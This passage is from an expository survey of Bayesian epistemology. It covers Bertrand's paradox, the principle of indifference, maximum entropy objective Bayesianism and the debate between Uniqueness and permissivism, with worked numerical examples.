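Shackel adds that not knowing how someone drew the chord is just more ignorance, so the principle should apply to the methods too. Giving equal credence to the three constructions yields an average of 13/36, or about 0.36. But there are infinitely many possible methods, and Shackel sees no neutral way to spread credence over them, so the paradox returns at the higher level. He concluded that there was no reason to expect anyone to show that the problem is well posed. For anyone who accepts the usual extension of the addition rule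 to infinitely many events, he thought, the paradox refutes the principle in its general form. (The maximum entropy principle does no better with the chord, according to Shackel and Rowbottom, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*.)

Shackel (2024) has since offered a solution in a book with the same title as his article, *Bertrand's paradox and the principle of indifference*. He uses a more general epistemic principle to limit the cases in which indifference applies.

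Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) replies to the book in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* that averaging over methods need not lead to a regress. Divide the possible distances between chord and centre into four equal intervals, and suppose that one way of throwing straws gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If you have no reason to favour any interval, you should give equal weight to every reordering of these numbers, and each interval's average probability is then 0.25. The result is the same whatever probabilities you start with. So every second-order prior that treats equal intervals alike gives the same even distribution, and you do not have to choose among them.

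This reply works only after you have decided which intervals count as equal. Sassoli de Bianchi proves that no probability distribution could stay the same if you were also free to stretch some intervals and shrink others, and concedes that indifference "cannot produce a notion of size out of nothing". He thinks the physical set-up has to provide that notion. The answer is 1/2 for a stick thrown across the circle, 1/3 for two pebbles thrown onto its rim, and 1/4 for a pebble that lands inside the circle and marks the chord's midpoint.

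If an agent knew that the cube factory's machine picked the amount of iron at random, she could spread her credence evenly over the cubes' possible volumes. Van Fraassen's example doesn't include that information, so she doesn't have this reason to choose volume over another quantity.

### Norton's alternative

Norton keeps the principle of indifference and rejects the assumption that degrees of belief must be probabilities. His strongest example, from the mathematician Richard von Mises, is a glass of wine and water with at most twice as much of one as of the other. If you spread your credence evenly over the ratio of wine to water, from 1/2 to 2, the probability that there is more wine than water is 2/3. If you spread it evenly over the ratio of water to wine, the probability is 1/3. The two ratios are mirror images, so any reason for preferring one is an equally good reason for preferring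 the other, whereas with the cubes someone might argue that length is more fundamental than volume.

A probability distribution can respect this one symmetry. If the probability is proportional to 1/*x*, for example, where *x* is either ratio, the answer is 1/2 on both descriptions. However, the less an agent knows, the more symmetries her beliefs must respect. Suppose she knows only that a quantity *x* lies between 0 and 1. She could describe it just as well by 1 − *x*, or by 1 − √(2*x* − *x*²), which also lies between 0 and 1. Applying either formula twice gives back *x*, so the old and new descriptions are as symmetrical as the two ratios. The first formula swaps the values below 0.5 with those above it, so each side must have a probability of 1/2. The second does the same around 0.29. That leaves no probability for values between 0.29 and 0.5. By repeating this reasoning at other points,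 Norton shows that no part of the range can have any probability.

Jaynes had already admitted that he did not see how to apply his method to the wine-and-water problem, and suggested that it might have more symmetries than any solution could satisfy.

Norton concludes that a completely ignorant agent should have the same degree of belief, which he calls *I*, in every proposition that could be either true or false. He reaches the same result by supposing that every proposition swaps places with its negation. Someone who knows nothing about the book's colour should believe "red", "not red" and "red or blue" each to degree *I*. But *I* cannot be a probability. The probability of "red or blue" is the sum of the probabilities of red and blue, so *I* would have to equal *I* + *I*. Only 0 satisfies that equation, and an agent with credence 0 in red has ruled red out.

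Norton therefore accepts that "red or blue" can have no more support than "red" alone, which White considers absurd. This is a serious problem for Norton. A ticket that pays if the book is red or blue wins whenever a ticket on red wins, and also wins if the book is blue. Anyone should prefer it at the same price, but Norton's degrees of belief don't reflect the difference. His state of ignorance is also incompatible with conditionalisation, so he needs another account of how an agent leaves that state as she learns.

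Norton mentions a rival approach, Ben Eva's, that avoids the first problem. In it, the agent doesn't compare her support for red with her support for blue, but she still counts "red or blue" as better supported than either alone.

### What a defender can answer

Defenders can reply that nobody is as ignorant as Norton's agent. People usually know something about where a quantity came from, and this gives them a reason to prefer one description. Norton responds that an agent may not know whether any such reason applies.

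A better reply is to weaken the principle. Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, states it as the rule that if swapping certain names leaves everything you know unchanged, it should leave your probabilities unchanged too. For Bertrand's chord, this requires only that probabilities stay the same when the circle rotates, which allows any answer from 0 to 1. If all you know about a number *x* is that it lies between 0 and 1, the rule doesn't restrict your credences at all. Swanson also argues that redescribing the number changes the problem, because once you give 1 − *x* its own name, you have two unknown numbers and cannot tell which was the original. A defender of the principle can use this to resist Norton's demand that one distribution respect every redescription.

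Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, also deny that the paradox undermines the principle. In their view, the paradox shows only that relabelling the possibilities does not always preserve an even distribution. They add that the principle cannot guarantee that the probabilities it assigns will predict what happens.

The modest version still helps with the coin of unknown bias. Swapping heads and tails changes nothing the agent knows, so her credence in heads on the first toss should be 1/2. But this symmetry doesn't justify the uniform prior over the coin's chance of heads, because the Beta(½, ½) prior also treats heads and tails alike. That prior is also uniform under another description, which replaces the chance with the angle whose squared sine equals it. With the stranger's bag, swapping toothpaste with everything else would change what the agent knows, so the principle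 doesn't give her even a first credence.

Norton notes that subjective Bayesians can also satisfy the principle by applying it to the whole range of priors that the evidence permits. For every permitted prior that favours red over blue, there must be another that favours blue over red to the same degree. This treats the two colours alike without contradiction, but it doesn't determine how confident the agent should be that the book is red.

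## Objective Bayesianism: fit the evidence, then stay as non-committal as possible

The principle of indifference is easiest to apply when an agent has the same evidence about every possibility. Often, though, she has evidence that distinguishes between them. She might have learned that one of an experiment's four outcomes has a chance of 0.1, and nothing about the other three. *Objective Bayesians* think she should fit her credences to her evidence and then make them as equal as the evidence allows.

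*Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (Williamson 2023) divides this advice into three norms. The *structural* norm requires credences to obey the probability axioms. The *evidential* norm requires them to satisfy any constraints the evidence imposes, and in particular to match known chances. The *equivocation* norm requires them to be otherwise as even as possible over the basic possibilities. With the four outcomes, the evidential norm sets one credence at 0.1, the structural norm leaves 0.9 for the other three, and the equivocation norm gives each of those 0.3.

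If the agent knows only that a chance has one of several values, the evidential norm permits any credence from the lowest value to the highest. For example, if she knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, she knows that its chance of heads is 0 or 1, but she may have any credence in heads from 0 to 1. The equivocation norm then selects 1/2.

The ideal of staying non-committal comes from Jaynes, but Williamson (2022) departs from him in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*. Williamson accepts that there are chances independent of anyone's beliefs, whereas Jaynes denied this, so his agents had no chances to match their beliefs to. Williamson also rejects conditionalisation as a general rule, though Jaynes relied on it. Jaynes wanted the evidence and the statement of a problem to determine a single answer, which Williamson does not promise.

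### Entropy and Jaynes's die

To apply the equivocation norm, the agent needs a measure of how even a set of credences is. Objective Bayesians use *entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 as a measure of information:

H(P) = −Σ P(ω) log P(ω)

The sum runs over the basic possibilities ω, and any possibility with a probability of 0 adds nothing. With logarithms to base 2, equal credence in four outcomes has an entropy of 2, and certainty about one of them has an entropy of 0. Credences of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 have an entropy of 1.90, compared with 1.76 for 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. According to the *maximum entropy principle*, the agent should choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit her evidence.

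In Jaynes's best-known illustration, you learn only that a die's long-run average is 4.5, rather than the 3.5 of a fair die. Many distributions would produce an average of 4.5. The die might even land on 4 half the time and on 5 the other half.

To find the distribution with the most entropy, imagine taking a tiny probability *e* from face 1 and another *e* from face 3, and adding both to face 2. The probabilities still add up to 1 and the average is still 4.5. The entropy changes by roughly *e* × log(p₁p₃ / p₂²). Unless this is zero, a small shift in one direction or the other would increase the entropy. At the maximum, therefore, p₁p₃ = p₂², which means that p₂/p₁ = p₃/p₂. The same reasoning applies to any three neighbouring faces, so each face must be more probable than the one before it by the same factor, *x*:

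pᵢ = xⁱ / (x + x² + x³ + x⁴ + x⁵ + x⁶)

This is called the exponential form because *x* can be written as e^ρ for some number ρ. For the average to be 4.5, *x* must be about 1.449, so ρ is about 0.371.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The method can go wrong if the agent uses only the numerical part of her evidence. Williamson (2005), in *Philosophies of Probability*, discusses a puzzle by Daniel Hunter in which Al and Bill are each deciding whether to go to a party. Clyde will make his decision after learning theirs. The probability that he goes is 0.1 if both the others are going, 0.5 if only one is and 0.8 if neither is. Maximising entropy under these constraints gives a credence of 0.48 that Al will go, which drops to 0.41 if the agent learns that Bill will. But how Clyde would react is not evidence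 about whether Al and Bill influence each other.

Williamson replies that she has left out her knowledge that Clyde's decision doesn't cause the other two. He adds a rule that her credences about Al and Bill should be the same as if she had never considered Clyde. This solves the puzzle, but in 2005 he had no general method for turning other non-numerical knowledge into constraints.

### Why choose the most even credences?

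In the same chapter, Williamson admitted that the usual arguments for the principle assume much of what they are supposed to prove. Jaynes started from the claim that credences should be non-committal, and later derivations from axioms assumed that some procedure should pick out the rational credences. Williamson thought the best reason for the principle was caution. If a patient's symptoms fit both flu and meningitis and nothing favours either, a doctor who gives meningitis a credence of 0 may fail to treat it. The example is a good argument against a credence of 0, but it doesn't support a credence of 1/2 over 0.3 or 0.8. A doctor can also be cautious by treating a disease she considers unlikely.

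His fuller argument makes caution precise. It starts with an agent who doesn't know what decisions she will face. She therefore needs a *default loss function*, which measures how much she should expect to lose by having a particular credence in whatever turns out to be true. Williamson places five conditions on it:

1. Being certain of the truth costs nothing.
2. The loss increases as her credence in the truth decreases.
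3. The loss depends only on her credence in the truth, however she divides the rest among the falsehoods.
4. If she treats two questions as independent, her losses on them add up.
5. The loss doesn't depend on which alternatives she listed alongside the truth.

Suppose her credence in the true answer to one question is *x* and her credence in the true answer to an independent question is *y*. Her credence that both answers are true is *x* × *y*, so the conditions imply that L(xy) = L(x) + L(y). Logarithms turn products into sums in this way, and the only functions that meet all five conditions are

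L(x) = −k log x

where *k* is a positive constant. If *k* is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, a credence of 1/2 in the truth costs 1 unit, a credence of 1/4 costs 2 and a credence of 1/8 costs 3.

The agent's *expected* loss is the average of her possible losses, weighted by the true chances, which she may know only in part. Williamson says she should choose the credences whose highest expected loss, across all the chances her evidence allows, is as low as possible. The table gives an example in which the first of four outcomes has a chance of 0.1.

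| Her credences in the four outcomes | Expected loss if the other 0.9 of chance is evenly spread | If it is all on outcome 2 | If it is all on outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.03 | 1.23 | 2.42 |

With the even credences, her expected loss is 1.90 wherever the remaining chance lies. If she divides the 0.9 unevenly, some outcome gets less than 0.3, and her expected loss is higher if the remaining chance is concentrated there. Moving the first credence away from 0.1 also raises her worst-case expected loss. Williamson proves a general version of this result, extending earlier work by Flemming Topsøe. If her evidence amounts to constraints on finitely many basic propositions, the probability function with maximum entropy has a lower worst-case expected loss than any other.

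The choice of a logarithmic loss is open to question, because if losses grew with the square of the error instead, the same worst-case reasoning would make the credences for Jaynes's die rise in equal steps, from 0.024 to 0.310. The worst-case rule is more questionable still, because none of the five conditions implies that an agent should protect herself against the worst set of chances instead of, say, minimising her average loss over all of them. The rule also resembles the caution of Ellsberg's subjects, who preferred bets with known chances. It is odd for an agent to use such caution to choose her credences if she will then maximise expected value, which rules out that caution when she bets.

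She could also keep every probability function that fits her evidence instead of choosing one. Williamson objects that such a credal set supports too few conclusions, since it often implies only that a probability lies between 0 and 1. In the example, maximum entropy gives the second outcome a probability of 0.3, whereas the credal set allows anything from 0 to 0.9. But the evidence only narrows the probability to that range. The additional precision comes from the equivocation norm, so its usefulness is no reason to think 0.3 is better supported.

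### Learning from a sample

With no evidence at all, maximising entropy gives every sequence of coin tosses equal probability. Carnap rejected this starting point because it prevents an agent from learning by conditionalisation. Williamson avoids the problem by having the agent draw a statistical conclusion first and then maximise entropy.

Suppose a doctor finds that 17 of a random sample of 100 people aged 21 develop a cough within a year. She wants to know how likely Cheesewright, another 21-year-old, is to develop one. She first decides how confident she must be before accepting an estimate. If accepting a correct estimate gains 1 unit, accepting a wrong one loses 19 and accepting none is worth 0, she should require a credence of 19/20, or 0.95. She then calculates a *95 per cent confidence interval*, using a method whose intervals contain the true frequency for about 95 per cent of samples.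 For her sample, the interval is roughly 0.10 to 0.26.

If she knows nothing that makes this sample special, her credence that the interval contains the true frequency should be about 0.95. This meets her threshold, so she accepts the interval as part of her evidence. Her credence that Cheesewright will develop a cough must then lie between 0.10 and 0.26, and the equivocation norm requires 0.26, the value nearest to 1/2. Likewise, if the interval were 0.7 to 0.8, her credence would be 0.7.

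The table applies the method to a coin of unknown bias, using exact 95 per cent intervals, and compares it with Laplace's rule.

| Heads | Confidence interval | Credence in heads by Williamson's method | By Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | 0.025 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 7 in 10 | 0.35 to 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 in 10 | 0.69 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 70 in 100 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
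| 700 in 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

After seeing seven heads in ten tosses, Williamson's agent still values a ticket that pays 100 dollars on heads at 50 dollars. Her credence also depends on what is at stake. If accepting a wrong interval would lose her 99 units instead of 19, she would need a 99 per cent interval. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, that requirement would lower her credence in heads from 0.67 to 0.66.

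The step from a confidence level to a credence is controversial. Mayo, in *Mayo Casualties of O-Bayesianism and Williamson response*, points out that two 95 per cent intervals for the same quantity may not overlap. An agent cannot then have a credence of 0.95 in each, because they cannot both contain the true value. Williamson's method applies only if the agent has no further relevant evidence, and a second sample would be further evidence. But he concedes that there is no general solution to the related problem of choosing which group's statistics to use when someone belongs to several groups. Statistics for a narrower group tend to come from fewer people, which makes the interval wider, and he leaves the choice partly to personal judgement.

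Background knowledge causes a similar difficulty. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz imagines 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin that someone has good reason to think is fair. She might reasonably attribute the result to luck instead of accepting an interval of about 0.22 to 0.38 for the chance of heads. Williamson agrees that knowing it is a coin may be enough to block the inference, but he leaves open what she should infer instead. An agent with a prior over the chances can work this out by updating that prior on the tosses. If she starts with Beta(50, 50), for example, her credence in heads becomes 0.40.

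### Masterton's alternative

When the evidence allows any chance from 0.7 to 0.8, choosing 0.7 may seem strange, since every other value is higher. Masterton (2015), in *Equivocation for the Objective Bayesian*, proposes that the agent instead spread her credence uniformly over the possible *chances* and adopt their average, which here is 0.75.

Landes and Masterton (2016), in *Invariant Equivocation*, develop the proposal with a coin that came from one of three machines. Machine A makes coins with a chance of heads between 0.48 and 0.52, machine B between 0.54 and 0.72, and machine C between 0.68 and 0.84. Williamson's method gives a credence of 0.5, because that is the most even value available, and the possibility that the coin came from B or C has no effect. Averaging over all the permitted chances gives about 0.67. (Landes and Masterton print 0.658 because of an arithmetical slip.)

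Neither answer would change if there were fifty machines of type C and only one of each other type, even though the coin would then almost certainly favour heads. *Invariant Equivocation* therefore recommends giving each machine equal credence and then averaging over the chances for each type, which gives (0.50 + 0.63 + 50 × 0.76) / 52, or about 0.75.

Masterton's average also follows from the loss argument if you drop the worst-case rule, because the average chance is the credence that minimises expected loss averaged over the possible chances. For the interval of 0.7 to 0.8, the two policies differ only slightly. In the worst case, where the true chance is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.881 for Williamson's credence of 0.7 and 0.891 for Masterton's credence of 0.75. In the best case, where the true chance is 0.8, the losses are 0.759 and 0.732.

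Averaging also has a serious weakness, because the result depends on how many other propositions the agent considers. Suppose she is interested in a proposition whose chance is between 0.7 and 0.8, and adds one irrelevant proposition to her language. If she averages over all the probability functions on the larger language, her credence falls from 0.75 to about 0.748. After ten irrelevant additions it is about 0.7005, almost exactly Williamson's answer of 0.7. These additions don't affect his answer, but according to Landes and Masterton it would change if she added statements about the chances themselves. Spreading her credence evenly over those statements would give her a credence of 0.75 in the original proposition. They call the comparison a 1–1 draw, though they expect averaging to suit the circumstances better in most cases.

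### The conflict with conditionalisation

Maximising entropy gives the same result as conditionalising when an agent starts with the most even credences and then becomes certain of something to which she gave positive credence. The results can differ when she learns about a chance or an average.

Suppose an agent knows that a die's long-run average is either 2.5 or 4.5 and is about to learn which. Williamson's evidential norm permits any average from 2.5 to 4.5, so maximising entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6, and her credence that the next throw will be a 3 or a 4 is 1/3. Whichever average she learns, that credence will fall to 0.28. If she conditionalised, her present credence would be a weighted average of her possible later ones, so it would already be 0.28.

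This could cost her money. Before the announcement she would pay 33.33 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars on a 3 or a 4, and afterwards she would sell it for 27.96 dollars. She loses 5.37 dollars either way. Philosophers often defend conditionalisation by constructing sure losses like this one from bets made at different times. Williamson (2011) replies that these arguments prove too much, because in some circumstances a bookmaker can exploit an agent however she changes her beliefs. Even if he is right, the die example remains awkward for his view, because the agent knows in advance that she will soon consider 1/3 too high, and that seems a good reason to lower it now.

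Williamson also argues that giving up conditionalisation has advantages. An agent who conditionalises can never revise a credence of 0 or 1, even if her evidence turns out to be mistaken. She can revise it if she instead maximises entropy afresh on her current evidence. She also doesn't need a language that can express every piece of evidence she might receive, so she needs no prior over a coin's possible chances.

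His main argument is that conditionalisation prevents credences from following chances properly. In a puzzle he devised with Christian Wallmann, the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and an agent has a credence of 0.3, based on weak evidence, that Fred's cancer will return. They ask how confident she should be of rain, supposing that either both things will happen or neither will. If her credence in both is *x*, her credence in neither is 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 + *x*, which is also *x*, so a conditionaliser must answer 1/2. Williamson thinks she should at least be allowed to go higher, because a known chance is much better evidence than a weakly supported hunch.

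In the puzzle, conditionalisation gives the 0.7 and the 0.3 equal influence, even though far more evidence supports one of them. But a conditionaliser can reply that the supposition links rain to something else she has an opinion about, so it is extra information about whether it will rain. Once she has such information, the Principal Principle doesn't require her credence in rain to match the chance.

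Another of his arguments also uses the Cheesewright example. Suppose 17 per cent of 21-year-olds develop a cough, but 97 per cent of those with tuberculosis do. It seems natural to have a credence of 0.17 that Cheesewright will develop a cough if you don't know whether he has tuberculosis, 0.97 if you know he does, and 0.17 if you know he doesn't. But if you update by conditionalising, the first credence must be a weighted average of the other two, which is possible only if you are already certain that he doesn't have tuberculosis.

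The obvious reply is that the last figure should be slightly lower. If 1 per cent of 21-year-olds have tuberculosis, the frequency of coughs among the rest is about 16.2 per cent, and the inconsistency disappears. Williamson answers that a mischief-maker could then upset any estimate by mentioning that Cheesewright lacks an unspecified trait that makes coughs more likely. But nearly everyone lacks at least one such trait, so a conditionaliser could treat this as almost no new information.

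### Choice of language and scientific laws

Maximum entropy spreads credence evenly over the basic possibilities that an agent's language can express, so different languages can lead to different credences. If her only relevant word is "colourful", her credence that an unseen book is not colourful is 1/2. If she instead has the words "red", "blue" and "green", each can be true or false of the book, which gives eight possibilities. The book is not colourful only if all three are false, so her credence is 1/8.

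Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská reply that an agent who adds the three colour words to her language should also add the fact that a book is colourful if and only if it is red, blue or green. Maximising entropy then lowers her credence that the book is not colourful from 1/2 to 1/8, because only one of the eight combinations of the four words allowed by that fact has the book not colourful. Williamson wrote in 2005, mistakenly, that her credence would stay at 1/2. A defender can still say that it fell because she gained evidence about how the words are related. Williamson cites a more general result that, if her evidence stays the same, adding new predicates doesn't change conclusions expressible in the old language, at least when the evidence constrains finitely many basic propositions.

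This protects an agent who only adds words, but two agents who start with different vocabularies can still disagree. Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller proved that, under modest assumptions, any rule that avoids such disagreements must permit every credence that fits the evidence. Williamson accepts that credences depend on language, and argues that this is defensible because a language contains implicit evidence. For example, if a community has dozens of words for snow, that is evidence about where it lives.

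This defence works best for broad features of an environment and poorly for particular cases. English has a word for toothpaste because people find the word useful, but that doesn't justify starting with a credence of 1/2 that the next object from the stranger's bag will be toothpaste.

General laws cause a different problem. If an agent has no evidence about ravens, her credence that *n* of them are all black is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 0 as *n* grows. In a language with names for infinitely many individuals, "all ravens are black" therefore gets probability 0, and every statement that names no particular individual gets either 0 or 1. Seeing a million black ravens might raise her credence that each further raven is black to 0.99999, but her credence that all of the infinitely many ravens are black would still be 0.

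Evidence that bears directly on the law can override this. If she learns that "everything is black" has a probability of 0.7, her credence that a particular thing is black becomes 0.7 + 0.3/2, or 0.85. But observations of individual things do not supply such evidence. Laplace's rule also gives a law about infinitely many cases a probability of 0, so maximum entropy is not the only method with this problem. The problem is more awkward for objective Bayesianism, though, because the equivocation norm was supposed to keep an agent's credences away from 0 and 1 unless her evidence forced them there.

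### Other rules for an objective prior

Many statisticians want a standard prior over an unknown quantity, which they can then update by conditionalisation. In the 1940s Harold Jeffreys proposed making the prior proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, I(θ), which measures how sensitive the probabilities of an experiment's possible results are to small changes in the quantity θ:

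π(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

For a fixed number of coin tosses, this rule gives the Beta(½, ½) prior. It yields equivalent priors however you describe the quantity, so it would not matter whether you described the cubes from van Fraassen's factory by length or volume.

However, the prior depends on how the experiment is designed. Suppose one statistician plans to toss a coin ten times and gets seven heads. Another plans to keep tossing until the seventh head, which also takes ten tosses. Jeffreys's rule gives the first a credence of 0.682 that the next toss will land heads and the second a credence of 0.667, although they may have watched the same tosses. The second prior is also *improper*, meaning its total probability is infinite instead of 1. Mayo mentions both problems and adds that such priors are meant to let the data dominate rather than to describe what anyone believes.

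José Bernardo's *reference prior*, from 1979, is the one under which an experiment can be expected to teach the most. It maximises the average distance between the prior and the posterior, meaning the distribution after the data *x* come in, as the number of repetitions of the experiment grows without limit:

∫∫ π(θ) f(x | θ) log [π(θ | x) / π(θ)] dx dθ

Here f(x | θ) is the probability of the data given θ. With a single unknown quantity, as in the coin example, the result is usually Jeffreys's prior. With several unknown quantities, the prior can depend on which one most interests the statistician, so two people with the same evidence but different questions may start from different priors.

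Ray Solomonoff, in the 1960s, proposed a prior that favours simplicity. Imagine encoding all possible observations as strings of 0s and 1s, and take a universal computer *U*, one that can imitate any other. The prior probability of a string *x* is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over the programs *p* that make *U* print something beginning with *x*, leaving out mere extensions of programs already counted. Each extra binary digit halves a program's weight, so a pattern that a 10-digit program can generate gets at least 1/1,024.

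No computer can calculate this prior exactly, and it depends on the choice of *U*, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. If each machine needs 20 binary digits to simulate the other, the priors can differ by a factor of up to about a million. Large amounts of data eventually make the choice unimportant, but three objects from a bag are too few.

### How objective is it?

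In 2005 Williamson wrote that an agent's evidence fully determines her credences when there are finitely many possibilities. By 2022 he was calling uniqueness, the claim that evidence determines credences, one of the "two dogmas of objective Bayesianism", alongside conditionalisation. He now allows credences to depend on an agent's language and on the goals that guide which statistical estimates she accepts.

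Sometimes there is also no most non-committal credence. If the maker of a coin guarantees only that heads is more likely than tails, the agent's credence in heads must be above 1/2, but whatever value she picks, another is closer to 1/2. Williamson would let her choose any value close enough to 1/2 for her purposes, such as 0.51 or 0.501. He describes the theory as very highly constrained, "but not uniquely constrained".

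## Whether rationality singles out one prior

The claim that Williamson gave up is known as *Uniqueness*. Ye (2019) states it as the thesis that a body of evidence makes only one attitude towards a given proposition rational. *Permissivism*, the denial of Uniqueness, implies that the same evidence sometimes makes more than one attitude rational. Permissivists usually attribute differences between rational attitudes to people's background beliefs, their goals, what they have at stake, or their *epistemic standards*, meaning how they weigh evidence.

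A permissivist can still hold that some degrees of confidence are unreasonable. She might say that two detectives with the same file could reasonably be 50 and 70 per cent confident that the butler did it, but that 5 per cent would be too low. A bolder permissivist would say that one detective could reasonably believe the butler is guilty while the other believes the butler is innocent. Permissivists also disagree about whether one person could rationally switch between two permitted attitudes without new evidence.

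### One attitude, or one number?

Uniqueness doesn't imply that the only rational attitude is a single number. Someone who accepts Uniqueness could think that the one rational attitude to the stranger's bag is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8. It's also possible to reject Uniqueness and think that 0.3 and 0.6 are both rational but no range is. Elga points out that his argument against imprecise credences doesn't support Uniqueness. If it works, every rational credence is a single number, but the evidence might still permit several numbers.

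| How many attitudes are rational? | Must a rational attitude be a single number? | A philosopher who thinks so | Rational credence that the next object is toothpaste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one | Yes | Roger White | One number, which she may be unable to work out |
| Only one | No | James Joyce | One range, which depends on what her evidence rules out |
| Sometimes several | Yes | Bruno de Finetti | Any number that is coherent with her other credences |
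| Sometimes several | No | Bas van Fraassen | Any of various numbers or ranges |

### White's pill

White published the best-known argument for Uniqueness in 2005. Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2023), in *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?*, count more than 80 papers on permissivism since then, and they disagree among themselves: Horowitz and Dogramaci defend Uniqueness, and Schoenfield rejects it. White's argument is easiest to follow with a juror who has heard all the evidence at a trial:

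1. Suppose the juror knows that the evidence makes it rational to believe the defendant guilty and equally rational to believe him innocent.
2. Then weighing the evidence carefully could lead her to either belief, and is no more likely to lead her to the true one.
3. So she would do just as well to take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random.
4. But taking such a pill is plainly not a rational way to decide whether someone is guilty.
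5. So the evidence cannot make both beliefs rational.

The argument applies only to people who know that their evidence permits both beliefs. A permissivist could avoid it by saying that nobody knows this, but she could then no longer point to particular cases. Most permissivists instead reject the second step, because the juror has her own standards, which she thinks are a good guide to the truth. If she reasons well by them, they lead her to one of the two beliefs.

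The same reply works for credences. Suppose an agent's standards give her a credence of 0.4 that the next object from the bag will be toothpaste, and she admits that other reasonable standards would give 0.6. Someone offers to sell her a ticket for 50 dollars that pays 100 dollars if the object is toothpaste. With a credence of 0.4, she declines. If a pill changed her credence to 0.6, she would buy the ticket and, by her present standards, lose 10 dollars on average. A pill with an even chance of giving her either credence would therefore cost her 5 dollars on average by those same standards, so she has a reason to refuse it.

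But a person may have acquired her standards for judging evidence by accident. Eagle imagines a researcher who chose her graduate school for an irrelevant reason, such as wanting to live near New York. Another school might have taught her standards by which the evidence she takes to support her favourite theory counts against it. Eagle thinks she can acknowledge this and keep her standards, because adopting standards means regarding them as reliable, and nobody can compare standards from a neutral position. She can consider people with other standards rational but unlucky. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, likewise argues that permissivism relieves some of the worries people have when they learn that their schools or communities shaped their beliefs.

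This reply makes it harder to say why rationality matters. The researcher's rivals can say that *she* is the unlucky one. If rational people can be so unlucky in their standards, it is unclear why anyone should expect rational credences to be more accurate than irrational ones. In *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality*, Schoenfield tries to turn this challenge against defenders of Uniqueness.

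The reply also helps least when an agent has no relevant standards, and most people have none that favour 0.4 over 0.6 for the stranger's bag. A permissivist could accept that such a person may pick a number arbitrarily. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue on grounds of accuracy that it can be rational to move arbitrarily from an imprecise credence to a precise one, but never the reverse. If they are right, White's pill would be harmless for someone with no definite opinion yet.

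Uniqueness doesn't help her find a number either. White allows that the one rational credence may not be available to us, so a believer in Uniqueness may also have to guess. If two people guess differently, Uniqueness implies that at least one of their credences is not rational, while permissivism allows both to be rational.

### Eagle's permissivism

In his January 2025 book, Eagle defends a permissivist version of objective Bayesianism. He thinks the problem of the priors arises because a prior should treat rival theories fairly but also let people learn from evidence. These demands conflict because an agent who gives every possible sequence of results the same probability learns nothing. A defender of Uniqueness has to find the one prior that balances the two demands correctly, and that prior would determine how quickly everyone should learn, for instance by fixing the value of λ in Carnap's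 formula. Eagle thinks reasonable people can learn at different speeds, because some are bolder than others in drawing conclusions.

Eagle holds that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis is objective once a prior is given, but that the logic of evidence does not determine which prior a scientist should use. He attributes scientists' general agreement to scientific training and to instinct, which natural selection may have shaped. Scientists also have a practical reason to follow their colleagues' standards. These factors explain the agreement without showing that the shared standards are correct, and Eagle admits that it is unsettling to think scientific rationality might involve luck or convention.

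One of Eagle's examples is the geologist J Harlen Bretz, who argued in the 1920s that a catastrophic flood had carved the Channeled Scablands of Washington State. Most geologists rejected the idea, partly because they preferred to explain landscapes by the slow processes they could still observe. Eagle wants an account on which both sides were rational, and they could have been if they started from different priors.

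Suppose, for example, that the landforms Bretz found were 50 times as probable if there had been a flood as if there had not. (The numbers are invented.) Someone who started with a credence of 0.2 in the flood would end up at 0.93, and someone who started with 0.001 would end up at only 0.05. Evidence later emerged of an enormous glacial lake that could have supplied the water. If that evidence was 1,000 times as probable with a flood as without one, the sceptic's credence would rise from 0.05 to 0.98.

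The case shows that people can disagree reasonably, but it is weaker evidence against Uniqueness, which applies only to people who share *all* their evidence. Bretz had studied the landscape closely, and his critics had their own years of experience. A defender of Uniqueness can say that each side had the one credence its evidence supported. We can rarely rule out this explanation in real disputes, because two people hardly ever have exactly the same evidence.

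### Do differences between priors wash out?

Subjective Bayesians are the most permissive. In the strict version of their view, every coherent prior is rational. Ramsey called it "a meaningless question" whether an agent's initial credences are justified. Someone facing the stranger could therefore be 2 or 98 per cent confident of toothpaste, provided the rest of her credences were consistent with it. Subjective Bayesians often argue that this does not make science a matter of taste, because shared evidence will bring people's credences closer together, as it did for the geologists.

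Mathematicians have proved several theorems of this kind. In one of the simplest, which Eagle takes from the philosopher Colin Howson, a hypothesis H predicts every result in an endless series. Let Hᵢ be its predictions for the first *i* results. If an agent gives H a credence above 0, then as *i* grows:

Cr(Hᵢ₊₁ | Hᵢ) → 1

So if the predictions keep coming true, she becomes almost certain of the next one. Her prior credence in Hᵢ can only fall as *i* grows, because longer lists of predictions are harder to get right. But it cannot fall below her credence in H, because H implies all of them. Since her credence in H is positive, her credence in Hᵢ must level off at a positive value. The ratio of each value to the one before, which is the conditional credence in the formula, therefore approaches 1.

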